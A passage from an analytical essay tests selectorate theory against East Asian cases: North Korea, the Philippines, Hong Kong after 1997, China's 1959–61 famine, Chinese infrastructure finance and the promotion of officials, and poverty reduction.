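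Gallagher and Hanson explain China's turn to markets in a similar way. In the early 1980s, Deng Xiaoping sent dozens of party officials to China's capitalist neighbours to see how far the country had fallen behind, and reformers gradually brought more people who gained from reform into the Central Committee. This kind of explanation is risky because one can always claim that a government's supporters wanted whatever it did. It is more convincing when their interests are clear beforehand, as with landlords who oppose land reform.

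### North Korea and the Philippines

North Korea faced a hostile neighbour backed by American troops and had no oil. Its ruling coalition consisted of the leader's family, party elites and military officers. It taught nearly everyone to read, and for a while its economy kept pace with the South's. It began to decline in the late 1970s, and a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people.

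North Korea's early decades fit systemic vulnerability reasonably well, but its later ones do not. Soviet aid had eased the country's shortage of resources. When that aid ended around 1991, the regime needed a more productive population more than ever, but it protected the army and heavy industry instead. Doner, Ritchie and Slater could reply that its rulers had little reason to fear unrest, since the state controlled people's food through rationing and allowed no independent organisations.

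Acemoglu and Robinson's model can accommodate North Korea on the same grounds, because a population that cannot organise does not constrain its rulers. But it does not explain why repression worked so much better in the North than in the South, whose generals also imprisoned opponents and shot demonstrators. Hanson and Gallagher argue that all these regimes faced external threats and scarcity, so the difference must lie in their coalitions. This explanation fits the North's resistance to reform, but the North's coalition was no more diverse during the decades when its economy grew. Selectorate theory has the same difficulty, since the coalition was small both when the economy grew and when the regime resisted reform.

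The Philippines presents the opposite problem. It held competitive elections until 1972 and has a higher W on the 2003 index than South Korea or Taiwan. But Gallagher and Hanson point out that it grew more slowly than either between 1950 and 1970. Its income per head rose by roughly two thirds, while income per head in South Korea and Taiwan more than doubled.

Growth does not measure public goods provision, however. In 1960 the Philippines and South Korea had almost identical enrolment rates, at about 95% in primary school and just over a quarter in secondary school. The two countries differed most clearly in land reform. Landowners were powerful in the Philippine Congress, and the 1955 reform law exempted all but the largest estates. This supports the argument about who belongs to the coalition. It also fits the systemic vulnerability argument, since the Philippines had American protection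 and valuable crops to export. The revolution constraint explains the case less well, because a peasant rebellion in the late 1940s and early 1950s won only limited concessions.

### Hong Kong before and after 1997

The best regional evidence for selectorate theory comes from a comparison of Hong Kong and Singapore. Wong (2017), in *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes*, uses Britain's transfer of Hong Kong to China in 1997 as a natural experiment. By his estimate, fewer than 20 people in London had a say in choosing the colonial governor, and the support of fewer than 10 was enough. After 1997 a committee chose Hong Kong's leader, and by 2012 it had 1,200 members, about 600 of whom made a majority. The winning coalition had grown at least sixtyfold, while its share of the selectorate (W/S) had stayed at about one half.

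Singapore's system did not change, so Wong uses it to estimate what would have happened in Hong Kong without the transfer. This method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Singapore from the change in Hong Kong. The table applies it to his spending figures, with 1992–96 as the starting point.

| Change in Hong Kong minus change in Singapore, percentage points of GDP | 1997–2001 | 2002–06 | 2007–11 |
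|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Social welfare | +1.1 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Health | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Housing | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| All four | +2.7 | +2.6 | +0.1 |

Wong concludes that public goods increased with coalition size. He finds no clear effect on private goods, which he measures mainly by corruption, and suggests they may depend on W/S instead. Corruption scores go back only to 1995, so they provide little evidence about the years before the transfer.

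Selectorate theory predicts the rise in education, welfare and health spending, but by 2007–11 a fall in housing spending had cancelled out nearly all of it. Hong Kong's first leader after 1997 had announced a large housing programme, then abandoned it during a recession under pressure from property developers with seats on the committee and in the legislature. Wong regards the cut as a private benefit to the developers, which is consistent with selectorate theory. The cut is also good evidence for Gallagher and Hanson's argument, because a coalition of the same size with fewer developers might have kept building.

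The predicted change is also far too small to account for an additional 2.7% of GDP. In the worked example, going from 10 supporters to 600 raises the public good's share of spending from 0.001% to 0.06%. Beijing's approval also mattered more to Hong Kong's leaders than the committee's vote, so the true coalition may have been outside the committee. With only two cases, Wong could not test the results statistically, and he advises caution.

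Singapore's place in the theory is uncertain. Wong counts half its voters, about 1.2 million people, as the winning coalition, which would make its housing and schools consistent with the theory. He acknowledges a solid case for counting only the PAP's Central Executive Committee, which would make Singapore an anomaly like China. Yet before 1997 Hong Kong, with a coalition of fewer than 10 people, spent a larger share of GDP than Singapore on all four services. Part of the gap arises because Singaporeans pay for much of their housing and medical care from compulsory savings that do not appear in the government's budget.

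### Whether a few successes matter

Defenders of selectorate theory can reply that it describes central tendencies and allows for exceptions. Gallagher and Hanson themselves cite research showing that both the best and the worst economic performances occur in authoritarian states. If autocracies vary that much, a few will do very well even when the average is poor, and looking only at the successes is misleading.

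However, chance is a poor explanation for so many successes in one region, where China and Vietnam followed South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The five cases are not independent evidence against the theory, because the countries learned from each other and sold to many of the same export markets. Together they suggest that something besides coalition size matters, but they are weaker evidence of what it is.

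Another possible explanation is that authoritarian regimes distribute benefits to serve their own aims, without waiting for popular demand, as Albertus, Fenner and Slater argue in *Coercive Distribution* (2018). North Korea's rations and Singapore's housing improvements both fit this idea, since people who depend on the state for food or a home have more to lose by opposing it.

China's neighbours offer clear precedents for its schools and ports, but not for its provision for people who are no longer productive, such as pensions for elderly farmers under one-party rule. Under authoritarian rule, South Korea and Taiwan gave priority to schools, basic health and insurance for soldiers, officials and industrial workers. South Korea introduced compulsory health insurance for employees of large firms in 1977 but covered the whole population only in 1989, two years after its transition to democracy.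 It extended its national pension scheme to farmers in 1995. In the same year, Taiwan introduced universal health insurance and an allowance for elderly farmers as it prepared for its first direct presidential election.

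## The famine of 1959–1961 and famine prevention since

China is more comparable to its own past than to its neighbours. The Communist Party governed during the deadliest famine on record and has since governed for more than sixty years without another, while China's score on the 2003 index of coalition size hardly changed.

### From record harvests to famine

In 1958 the government merged China's collective farms into people's communes, which organised work, stored the harvest and fed their members in communal kitchens. The communes were part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise within a few years. They paid people no more for working harder, and they lost workers to steel furnaces and building sites. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that 41 million people, about a fifth of the agricultural workforce,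 left farming between 1957 and 1958. Mao had already forced cautious colleagues, including Premier Zhou Enlai, to confess their errors, and cautious provincial leaders had lost their posts.

Officials competed to please Mao. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of 15 tonnes per hectare. By September a claim for rice in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, more than a hundred times a normal yield. All 22 provinces for which Fan and his co-authors have figures overstated their 1958 harvest, by 13% in Jilin and by more than 300% in Shandong. The vice-premier for agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still guaranteed Mao at least 375 million tonnes of grain. The true figure was about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less, and in 1959 the area sown with grain fell by about a tenth.

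Grain output fell by 15% in 1959, but procurement, the compulsory purchase of grain for cities, exports and reserves, rose by at least a tenth. Net exports reached 4.2 million tonnes, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and stayed high in 1960. Exports over the two years totalled 6.9 million tonnes, enough to give about 34 million people 2,000 calories a day for a year. State granaries held another 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

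In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false harvest reports. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting good harvests. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. News of the deaths reached Mao only in October 1960. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, learned how severe the famine was when he spent several weeks in his home province in 1961. The government then cut grain procurement, sent workers back to their villages and imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in a year.

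The official explanation was bad weather. Li and Yang (2005) attribute 61% of the fall in output to two policies: moving resources out of farming, and taking so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work properly.

### How many people died

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the death toll from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Another demographer, Judith Banister, estimated 30 million.

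Estimates of the death toll vary widely because local registers missed many deaths, so demographers reconstruct the toll from later censuses and surveys. They must assume how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the three-year toll by about 2 million. Dikötter relied more on party archives, where he found local counts higher than the published ones. The famine also prevented perhaps 30 million births, which should be counted separately, though popular accounts sometimes add them to the deaths.

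### Quotas that did not adjust

Meng et al. calculate that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the poor harvest and heavy procurement of 1959. What remained came to about 2,300 calories per person per day on average. They estimate that people needed about 800 to survive, and about 1,900 for heavy labour and healthy child development. Even if 800 is too low, the average was well above what people needed to survive. For famine to occur, some places must therefore have had far less food than others.

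Using data from 19 provinces, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that death rates were higher where the land produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, they estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern at county level, using the 1990 census to count the survivors born in each year. Small cohorts indicate a severe famine, and the cohorts were smallest in counties with good growing conditions.

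"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" explains the famine as a result of Beijing setting each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and taking a larger share from productive regions. A numerical example in the paper has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
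| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a simplified example, a country grows 336 tonnes of grain in a bad year and needs only 300, yet people in its more fertile region go hungry because the state bases its quotas on the expected harvest. To test this explanation, Meng et al. estimated the harvest that planners would have expected in each province and subtracted the actual one. Mortality rose with the gap, and they calculate that rigid quotas account for 32–43% of famine deaths.

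Fan and colleagues object that earlier quotas had not been rigid. When floods ruined Hubei's harvest in 1954, Beijing cut the province's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it grain. Across provinces, procurement followed output in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. In their view, procurement stopped following output because Beijing no longer knew how much the provinces were producing.

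The researchers compared two decisions to find out who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the procured grain to sell back to villages. By 1959, provincial officials were selling more back where the famine was worse, which is good evidence that they knew. Beijing did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961, but this is weaker evidence that it did not know, because leaders who knew and put cities and exports first would have acted the same way. A few reports of grain shortages did reach Beijing in 1959, and it told the officials concerned to solve the problem themselves.

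The two explanations are compatible. False reports raised the quotas, and people starved because the quotas were not adjusted to the actual harvest. Meng and co-authors add that the quotas were fixed because local leaders tended to hide grain in ordinary years by underreporting the harvest.

### Careers and false reports

Provincial leaders differed in how much grain they took. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, linked this to rank in the party's Central Committee, which has full members and, below them, non-voting alternates. Alternates could gain a great deal of status and privilege if they became full members, while full members had little hope of rising further because veterans of the revolution filled the Politburo. Kung and Chen found that excess procurement was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternates, and the excess death rate about 1.1 per thousand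 higher. They calculated that rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors warn that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared full members and alternates who ranked close to the dividing line, and found a difference in procurement three times the average difference. But the editors list that article among those that examine the errors, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Meng and colleagues found that, after they accounted for productivity, measures of political zeal explained very little of the difference in mortality between provinces.

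The evidence that officials lied to protect their careers is much stronger than the evidence that alternates lied more. In principle, a ruler can correct for lying if every province exaggerates equally, for example by halving the figures if they all report double their harvest. This fails when some provinces exaggerate more than others. Suppose Shandong and Jilin each harvest 100 units and exaggerate as much as they did in 1958, so that Shandong reports 408 and Jilin 113. A ruler who halves both figures and takes 30% of the result will demand 61 units from Shandong, most of its harvest, and 17 from Jilin.

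Selectorate theory helps explain why officials lied, although its basic model does not account for information. Insiders who are easy to replace are reluctant to report bad news. The famine also complicates Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's claim that autocrats can suppress a free press without slowing growth much. Mao controlled the newspapers and banned private grain markets, which deprived him of public reports and prices that could have shown him the shortage.

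### Democracy and famine in India

The economist Amartya Sen generalizes from such cases in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), writing that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" with a relatively free press. Newspapers report that people are starving, and a government that does nothing faces criticism from opposition parties and may lose the next election. Preventing a famine is also fairly cheap, since its victims are usually poor people who cannot buy food, and public employment can restore their incomes. India's last great famine was in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. In 1973, an elected Indian government prevented a famine after a severe drought.

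The main dispute over India concerns the state of Bihar in 1966–67. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, argues that Bihar suffered a famine by Sen's own definition. Sen's defenders can reply that it was not a "substantial" one, because officials counted a few thousand starvation deaths and the true number, though probably higher, was far below China's. This is fair, but it makes Sen's claim harder to test, since nobody has said how many deaths are substantial. Food crises also killed people in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments.

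Factors other than democracy also helped India prevent famine. British officials had drawn up rules for famine relief in the 1880s, and large famines had become rarer well before independence. In 1966 India imported about 10 million tonnes of grain, mostly from the United States. Still, India was importing food during a shortage, whereas China exported food during its own shortage in 1959.

In ordinary years, India had much higher mortality than China. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Drèze and Sen compare a death rate of 12 per thousand in India with 7 in China. In an Indian population of 781 million, the difference comes to 3.9 million more deaths a year. Every eight years, India lost more people to its higher ordinary mortality than Drèze and Sen believed China had lost in the famine. These death rates are from the 1980s and aren't adjusted for age structure, but most of the gap had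 opened under Mao. Indian life expectancy rose from 33 years at independence to 52 around 1980, according to an essay in the New York Review of Books. China's had reached the mid-sixties by then.

Drèze and Sen explain the contrast partly by what makes news. Starving crowds embarrass a government at once, while a child who dies of diarrhoea in an ordinary year attracts little attention. This is hard to reconcile with selectorate theory, under which a government that needs millions of votes should do better on clinics and clean water as well as on disasters. China's health gains under Mao took little from the coalition because they came cheaply, through vaccination, sanitation drives and village health workers with a few months' training, but the same measures would have been cheap for India too.

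### What changed after 1961

Sen claims that democracy is enough to prevent famine, which leaves open whether a dictatorship can also prevent it. China at first prevented famine by taking less grain from farmers. Meng and colleagues report that procurement fell from almost 30% of output in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and stayed between 6% and 19% for the next twenty years. China also became a net importer of grain. Families cooked and stored their own food again and could grow some on private plots.

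Quotas remained, but they were low enough that a mistake was less dangerous. If planners in the numerical example halved region A's quota to 53 tonnes, its people would have 147 tonnes in a bad year instead of 94, and the city could make up its loss with imports. Harvests per person later fell by 5–10% several times without causing a famine.

Between 1978 and 1984, household farming replaced the communes. Families contracted land, delivered a quota and kept or sold the rest. This system also brought the rapid rural growth of those years. It mattered for food security because farmers now held the grain they grew, and prices in reopened markets rose when food was short. The central government set up a national grain reserve in 1990 and later made provincial governors answerable for local supply. China now imports around 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mainly for animal feed and cooking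 oil.

Official reporting improved less than farming did. From the 1980s the national statistics bureau ran its own rural survey teams, which made Beijing less dependent on local governments for harvest figures. Yet in 1998 officials in Nanling, a county in Anhui province, filled a granary with borrowed grain before Premier Zhu Rongji came to inspect it. Officials have since concealed epidemics and falsified pollution data. Deceiving a premier about one granary no longer puts a county at risk of starvation, because its people's access to food does not depend on what he knows.

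### One coalition score, two outcomes

The coalition's measured size cannot explain this change, since it was practically the same before and after. The closest comparison is between 1960 and the later years up to Mao's death in 1976, because the party, the leader and collective farming were all still in place. A defender of selectorate theory could argue that the real coalition widened after the famine, since Mao faced unusual criticism at a meeting of 7,000 officials in 1962, and Liu Shaoqi and others began running much of the economy. But famine did not return even after Mao purged Liu and concentrated power in his own hands again during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966.

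The famine is not strong evidence for the theory either. A selfish ruler with a tiny coalition might not care whether peasants starve, but he would care about the harvests he taxes. The Great Leap Forward ruined those harvests and damaged Mao's standing in the party. The theory assumes that rulers know what their policies will produce, but Mao badly misjudged the effects of his.

Food security since the famine is not much of an anomaly for selectorate theory either, because farmers who have enough to eat grow more for the state to tax.

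Fear of revolt may also have played a part, although it seems to have been weak while people were starving. Hunger and travel restrictions made it hard for villagers to organise, and no uprising seriously threatened the regime. Afterwards the government blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and let peasants punish some of those officials. Its leaders evidently thought they could still lose the countryside's support once people had the strength to act.

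## Roads, railways and officials' careers

Preventing famine cost little once the government stopped taking so much grain from farmers. Roads, railways and power lines are a harder test for selectorate theory, because the Chinese state has spent trillions of yuan on them, money its leaders could have paid to supporters.

China opened its first expressway in 1988 and its first 350 km/h railway in 2008. The road figures below come from Xinhua's interview with transport officials on the draft Highway Law (2026) and CCTV News's report on transport investment in 2025 (2026). The railway figures come from Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026).

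| Network | Earlier length | Length at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressways | 8,700 km (1998) | 199,400 km |
| All roads | 1.27 million km (1998) | 5.58 million km |
| High-speed railways | 37,900 km (2020) | 50,400 km |
| All railways | 146,300 km (2020) | 165,000 km |

Total road length increased partly because statisticians began counting village roads in the mid-2000s. The government connected the last households without electricity in 2015, and the power grid had about 920,000 km of high-voltage lines by 2023. China plans to have 70,000 km of high-speed railway by 2035, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

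### How the state paid

Beijing planned the main routes, but local governments had to raise much of the money. A 1994 tax reform gave the central government a larger share of revenue and left most spending to local governments. That year's budget law barred them from borrowing, so they set up companies, called local government financing vehicles, to borrow on their behalf.

In a typical project, a city took farmland on its outskirts, compensated the farmers for its value as farmland and transferred it to a financing vehicle, which used the land as security for a state bank loan to build a road. The road made nearby plots more valuable, and the city sold developers the right to use them for up to 70 years. It could then repay the loan or borrow more for the next road. This worked only while land prices rose. Income from land sales peaked at about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 and had fallen by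 more than two fifths by 2024.

The 2008 financial crisis sped up construction. Beijing announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about an eighth of that year's GDP, and assigned 1.5 trillion of it to transport and power grids. The central government supplied only about 1.2 trillion of the total, and local governments borrowed much of the rest. New bank lending roughly doubled in 2009.

Expressways depend on a 1984 policy that lets governments borrow to build a road and repay the loan from tolls. According to the Chongqing transport bureau's commentary on its 2021 toll-road bulletin, debt covered 72% of the cost of the city's toll roads, and some projects took out new loans to pay for interest and maintenance. The national share was 68% in 2021, according to the Ministry of Transport.

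The debt on tolled expressways had risen by 81% from the figure in the ministry's toll-road table for 2015, to 7.49 trillion yuan, while their length had grown by 38%. Dividing the additional investment by the additional length gives about 113 million yuan per kilometre, compared with an average of 54 million for the network in 2015. Inflation, widening schemes and mountainous terrain account for some of the difference, but later expressways were clearly more expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues report in a 2026 review of the toll-road industry that expressway investment fell in 2025 as large-scale new building slowed.

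The national railway operator, China State Railway Group, owes about 6.2 trillion yuan, according to the news digest Chinascope's summary of a report in the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao*. Yicai Global's *China State Railway Grows First-Half Earnings on Robust Demand, Lower Debt Ratio* (2026) gives the company's profit for the first half of 2026 as 1.85 billion yuan on revenue of 589 billion. That was a record for the period, but only 0.3% of revenue.

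The financing vehicles owe far more. The International Monetary Fund estimated their debt at 57 trillion yuan in 2022, nearly half of GDP, though this includes debt for housing, industrial parks and some of the toll roads. In 2024 Beijing began a programme to move 10 trillion yuan of hidden local debt onto official books at lower interest rates. Luo and Fang (2026), in *Results and Challenges of Financing Vehicles' Debt Reduction*, examined the accounts of 3,055 financing vehicles and found that their debt grew in 2025 at one of the slowest rates in about a decade.

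Borrowing on this scale matters for selectorate theory because the ruler in its basic model cannot borrow. A Chinese mayor could build a road with borrowed money and leave the debt to his successor. Until 2015, the government also capped the interest banks could pay savers, who therefore bore some of the cost. These projects thus cost the coalition less than their full price.

### What the public gained

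Expressways make up 3.6% of China's road length but carry more than half of its road freight, measured by weight and distance. High-speed trains carry about 10 million passengers a day. Governments tend to build where the economy is already growing, so heavy use does not prove that a project raised incomes.

Banerjee, Duflo and Qian (2012), in *On the Road*, avoided this problem by drawing straight lines between historically important cities. Counties near a line were more likely to get good transport simply because they lay between two of these cities. They had moderately higher output per person than counties farther away, but did not grow faster.

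Other researchers measure market access, which adds up the customers a place can reach and gives less weight to those who are costly to reach:

market access of place i = Σ (income of place j)/(cost of travel from i to j)^θ.

The sum runs over all other places, and a larger θ means that distance reduces trade more. A new road raises market access at both ends, but it can hurt the smaller end if factories there now face competition from a large city. Faber (2014), in *Trade Integration, Market Size, and Industrialization*, found that expressways slowed industrial growth in small counties they happened to cross between big cities. Baum-Snow and colleagues (2020) likewise found that a region's leading city tended to gain at the expense of its hinterland.

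The country as a whole probably still gained. Roberts and colleagues (2012) estimated that the expressway network had raised real income by about 6% by 2007. Lin (2017), in *Travel Costs and Urban Specialization Patterns*, found that a high-speed rail connection raised a city's employment by about 7%, although some of those jobs may have moved from unconnected cities.

Rural roads may have been better value than bullet trains, though they attract less attention. Fan and Chan-Kang (2005), in *Road Development, Economic Growth, and Poverty Reduction in China*, estimated that each yuan spent on low-grade roads, most of them rural, produced about four times as much GDP as a yuan spent on high-grade roads, and lifted more people out of poverty. China had 4.71 million km of rural roads in 2025, about 84% of its road network. Farmers have paid no agricultural tax since 2006, so the state directly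 recovers little of what it spends on these roads.

### Contracts, kickbacks and cheap land

Liu Zhijun, the railway minister from 2003 to 2011, oversaw the first years of high-speed rail construction. In 2013 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for abusing his power and taking about 65 million yuan in bribes. He had helped a businesswoman, Ding Shumiao, influence who won railway contracts. Prosecutors said she had arranged contracts worth about 180 billion yuan and the winning firms had paid more than 3 billion yuan in fees.

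People closer to the top of the political system received larger favours in land sales. Ting Chen and James Kung (2019), in *Busting the "Princelings"*, studied more than a million sales between 2004 and 2016. Firms linked to Politburo members paid 55–60% less than other buyers for comparable land. Provincial party secretaries who gave these discounts were about 23% more likely to rise to national office. After Xi Jinping sent inspectors to the provinces and replaced their leaders, the discounts shrank by roughly a third to two fifths. Kung also co-wrote the famine study whose core findings are now in doubt, but the land study uses separate data.

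The discounts look very much like the private goods in selectorate theory. Local officials gave public wealth to people connected to the Politburo, and superiors rewarded the officials with promotion. Cities could have spent the money they lost on these sales on roads.

Kickbacks are a less convincing reason for building the railways in the first place. The fees in Ding's case were less than 2% of the contracts' value, so the government spent about 60 yuan on railways for every yuan that went to her and her associates. A ruler who only wanted to pay them could have done it far more cheaply. Ordinary contract profits were larger than the illegal fees, and state-owned steel, cement and construction companies also gained. But even at a 10% profit margin, the government has to spend 10 yuan on construction for a contractor to earn one.

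Someone who thinks rents were the main motive could answer that leaders cannot hand out cash as freely as the model assumes. Construction is an attractive way to reward supporters because state banks will finance a bridge but not a bribe, and the company that builds it can keep the profits legally. This does not explain why the government built so many projects that people use, when useless ones would have paid contractors just as well.

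### Were the projects worth their cost?

Some projects may have been nearly useless. *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) examined 95 Chinese road and rail projects built between 1984 and 2008. They went over budget by 31% on average, about as much as projects in rich democracies. Where the researchers could compare costs with benefits, costs were higher in 55% of projects, and only 28% were clearly productive. The researchers predicted a national financial crisis unless China built less and chose its projects better.

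The sample consists of projects, mostly roads, with loans from international development banks, so it may not represent other projects. It also provides little evidence about high-speed rail, nearly all of which opened later. Judging projects one at a time can miss network effects, since a line becomes more useful when others connect to it.

In *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (2019), the World Bank estimated that the 2015 high-speed network earned an economic return of 8% a year, counting travellers' time savings as well as fares. Construction cost about two thirds as much per kilometre as in other countries, which is evidence against the idea that contractors' profits were the main purpose. However, the World Bank had lent money for some of the lines. China has also more than doubled the network since 2015, partly by extending it into poorer, less densely populated regions, where the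 return is probably lower.

The crisis has not arrived in the form that Ansar and his co-authors predicted, but the property slump and the refinancing of local debt show that their concern about borrowing was reasonable. Whether a railway with a poor return is an anomaly for selectorate theory depends on how much people use it. A line that loses money is a real sacrifice if villagers rely on it, but mainly a payment to contractors if the trains run empty.

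### When is a road a private good?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of selectorate theory's founders, have counted road building as a private good. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, they studied how the Tanzanian government treated 119 districts after the 2005 election. They used the second-placed party's votes in each district as the size of the coalition the ruling party needed, because the ruling party had to win just over that number.

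Districts where the ruling party needed fewer votes to win spent a larger share of their budgets on roads and received more vouchers for maize seed. Districts where it needed more votes, and therefore a larger coalition, had better access to health care, lower infant mortality and more homes with electricity. A coalition twice as large was associated with a 57% increase in the share of homes with electricity. Education spending showed no clear relationship with coalition size. Because the data cover only one election, the researchers could not account for the roads and clinics that districts already had.

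Bueno de Mesquita and Smith classify roads as private goods because large construction projects offer opportunities for graft. They acknowledge that roads also help workers travel and government opponents organise. If their classification also holds in China, the theory predicts that a small coalition will build many expressways, and much of the anomaly disappears.

The opportunity for graft isn't enough to make something a private good, because clinics and power lines also need contractors, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count health care access and home electrification as public goods. A better test is how much of the spending insiders kept and who uses the result. By that standard, an expressway between two rich cities is a weak anomaly, because it raises output, enriches contractors and carries officials' cars. A paved road to a poor village is a stronger one, and so is the connection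 of the last households to the grid, which was expensive per household.

### How the party evaluates officials

A county leader may pave a village road to please his superiors. Under cadre evaluation, each level of government sets targets for the level below, assigns points to them and ranks officials by their results. The party's organisation departments, which manage appointments, also interview an official's colleagues and review his record before the party committee decides whether to promote him.

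Edin (2003) explains in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* that officials' targets carry different weights. Missing a soft target, such as one for cultural activities, does an official little harm. Hard targets, typically for growth and tax revenue, affect bonuses and careers. A few have veto power, so an official who misses one loses credit for everything else that year. If a county leader earns 95 points out of 100 but allows a large protest in a year when social order is a veto item, his superiors can disregard his score. Birth control was a veto item for decades, and Beijing later gave similar weight to poverty, air pollution and workplace deaths.

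Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Target Setting in Tournaments*, found that provinces usually set higher growth targets than the central government, and cities set higher ones than their provinces. Officials at every level wanted a margin of safety and a chance to outdo neighbouring governments.

The party also moves officials around to keep them from building local power bases. County leaders generally cannot serve in their home county, and nobody may hold the same leading post for more than ten years, though many leave after three or four years. Retirement ages depend on rank, so an official who misses a promotion by a certain age may have no further chance.

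These rules favour roads over less visible projects. A new road can open within a few years and is easy to show to a visiting superior. Construction spending also counts towards GDP at once, even if hardly anyone uses the road. Repairs to old water pipes may do residents more good, but they look less impressive. In *Incentives and Outcomes* (2013), Wu and colleagues found that Chinese city leaders who spent more on transport infrastructure were more likely to be promoted, while those who spent more on the environment were not.

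### Does growth win promotion?

Many economists believe that competition for promotion explains much of China's growth. In their account, a national boom helps all provincial leaders equally, so to win promotion a leader has to make his province grow faster than the others.

The classic evidence is *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), in which Li and Zhou followed 254 provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster during their time in office were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. A one-standard-deviation increase in average growth raised the chance of promotion by about a third.

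Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied the ranks of Central Committee members and found no evidence that strong growth led to a higher rank at any party congress since the reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected mattered instead. This result fits selectorate theory better, since a ruler needs loyal people in his coalition and revenue to reward them.

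The two studies measured different outcomes. An official can move to a better provincial post without gaining rank in the Central Committee, and some moves that look like promotions lead to ceremonial jobs. Both studies rely on growth figures that officials may have inflated. Leaders may also send their protégés to provinces that are about to do well. Manion (2023) reviews this literature in *Political Selection in China* and calls the findings of the statistical studies "greatly disparate".

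Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that economic growth improved provincial leaders' chances of promotion more if they had ties to top leaders. This may be because top leaders are more willing to promote a capable ally than a capable stranger, who could become a rival.

Landry, Lü and Duan's *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) offers another way to reconcile the findings. It compares counties, cities and provinces between 1999 and 2007 and finds that performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels. The party can safely reward a county leader for performance because he poses no threat to the general secretary, but a successful provincial leader is a possible challenger, so loyalty counts for more at that level.

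Rewarding officials for growth would help to explain China's roads, because counties and cities build most of them. But it does not explain why top leaders wanted growth enough to make it a target. They may have wanted revenue, feared unrest or believed in development. Cadre evaluation would give local officials a reason to pursue any of these aims, or others. In 2013 the party told evaluators to stop ranking officials by GDP alone, so studies of these rewards, which mostly use earlier data, may describe Xi's China poorly.

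### Leaders with local careers

Provincial leaders are influenced by more than evaluation from above. Persson and Zhuravskaya (2010), in *Elite Capture in the Absence of Democracy*, compared party secretaries who had built their careers in the province they led with those who had built theirs elsewhere. Only the local secretaries owed their rise partly to the province's officials and company managers.

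The data cover 30 provinces from 1980 to 2005, and about 38% of the appointments went to local leaders. Provinces under local leaders spent a larger share of their budgets on education, health care, culture and science, employed more primary school teachers and relied less on non-tax fees from businesses. They also had less construction.

Beijing might have sent outsiders to provinces that already had particular problems, so Persson and Zhuravskaya used changes in the national leadership, which affected who received provincial posts for reasons unrelated to local policy. The differences remained. They also found that neither local knowledge nor personal preferences explained the results. They conclude that local elites wanted some of the same things as the public, such as good schools, and could expect these from a leader they had helped.

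Selectorate theory can explain this result if a local leader depends on provincial elites as well as on Beijing, and so has a larger coalition than an outsider. His province then gets more services and less construction, much like the Tanzanian districts where the ruling party needed more votes. Gallagher and Hanson's argument about what supporters want also explains it, because both leaders had small groups of supporters, but only the local leader's supporters had children in the province's schools.

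## Poverty reduction since 1978

By the official count, the number of poor people in rural China fell from 770 million in 1978 to about 5.5 million in 2019. Few of them had any influence on who ruled the country. Most escaped poverty by earning more, often after the government stopped preventing them from doing so, which required little sacrifice from the winning coalition. If the state had instead paid to raise their incomes, the decline in poverty would be a much larger anomaly for selectorate theory than roads to poor villages.

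### How the count depends on the line

A poverty line is the income or consumption below which a person counts as poor. To compare countries, the World Bank converts currencies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower cost of living in poorer countries. It bases its international poverty lines on the lines that national governments set.

The main figures for China come from the World Bank's *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), a joint study with the Development Research Center, a research institute under China's cabinet, and from a background paper for the same project, *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China* (Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov 2021). The background paper compares several poverty lines, which the table gives in dollars per person per day at 2011 purchasing power parity.

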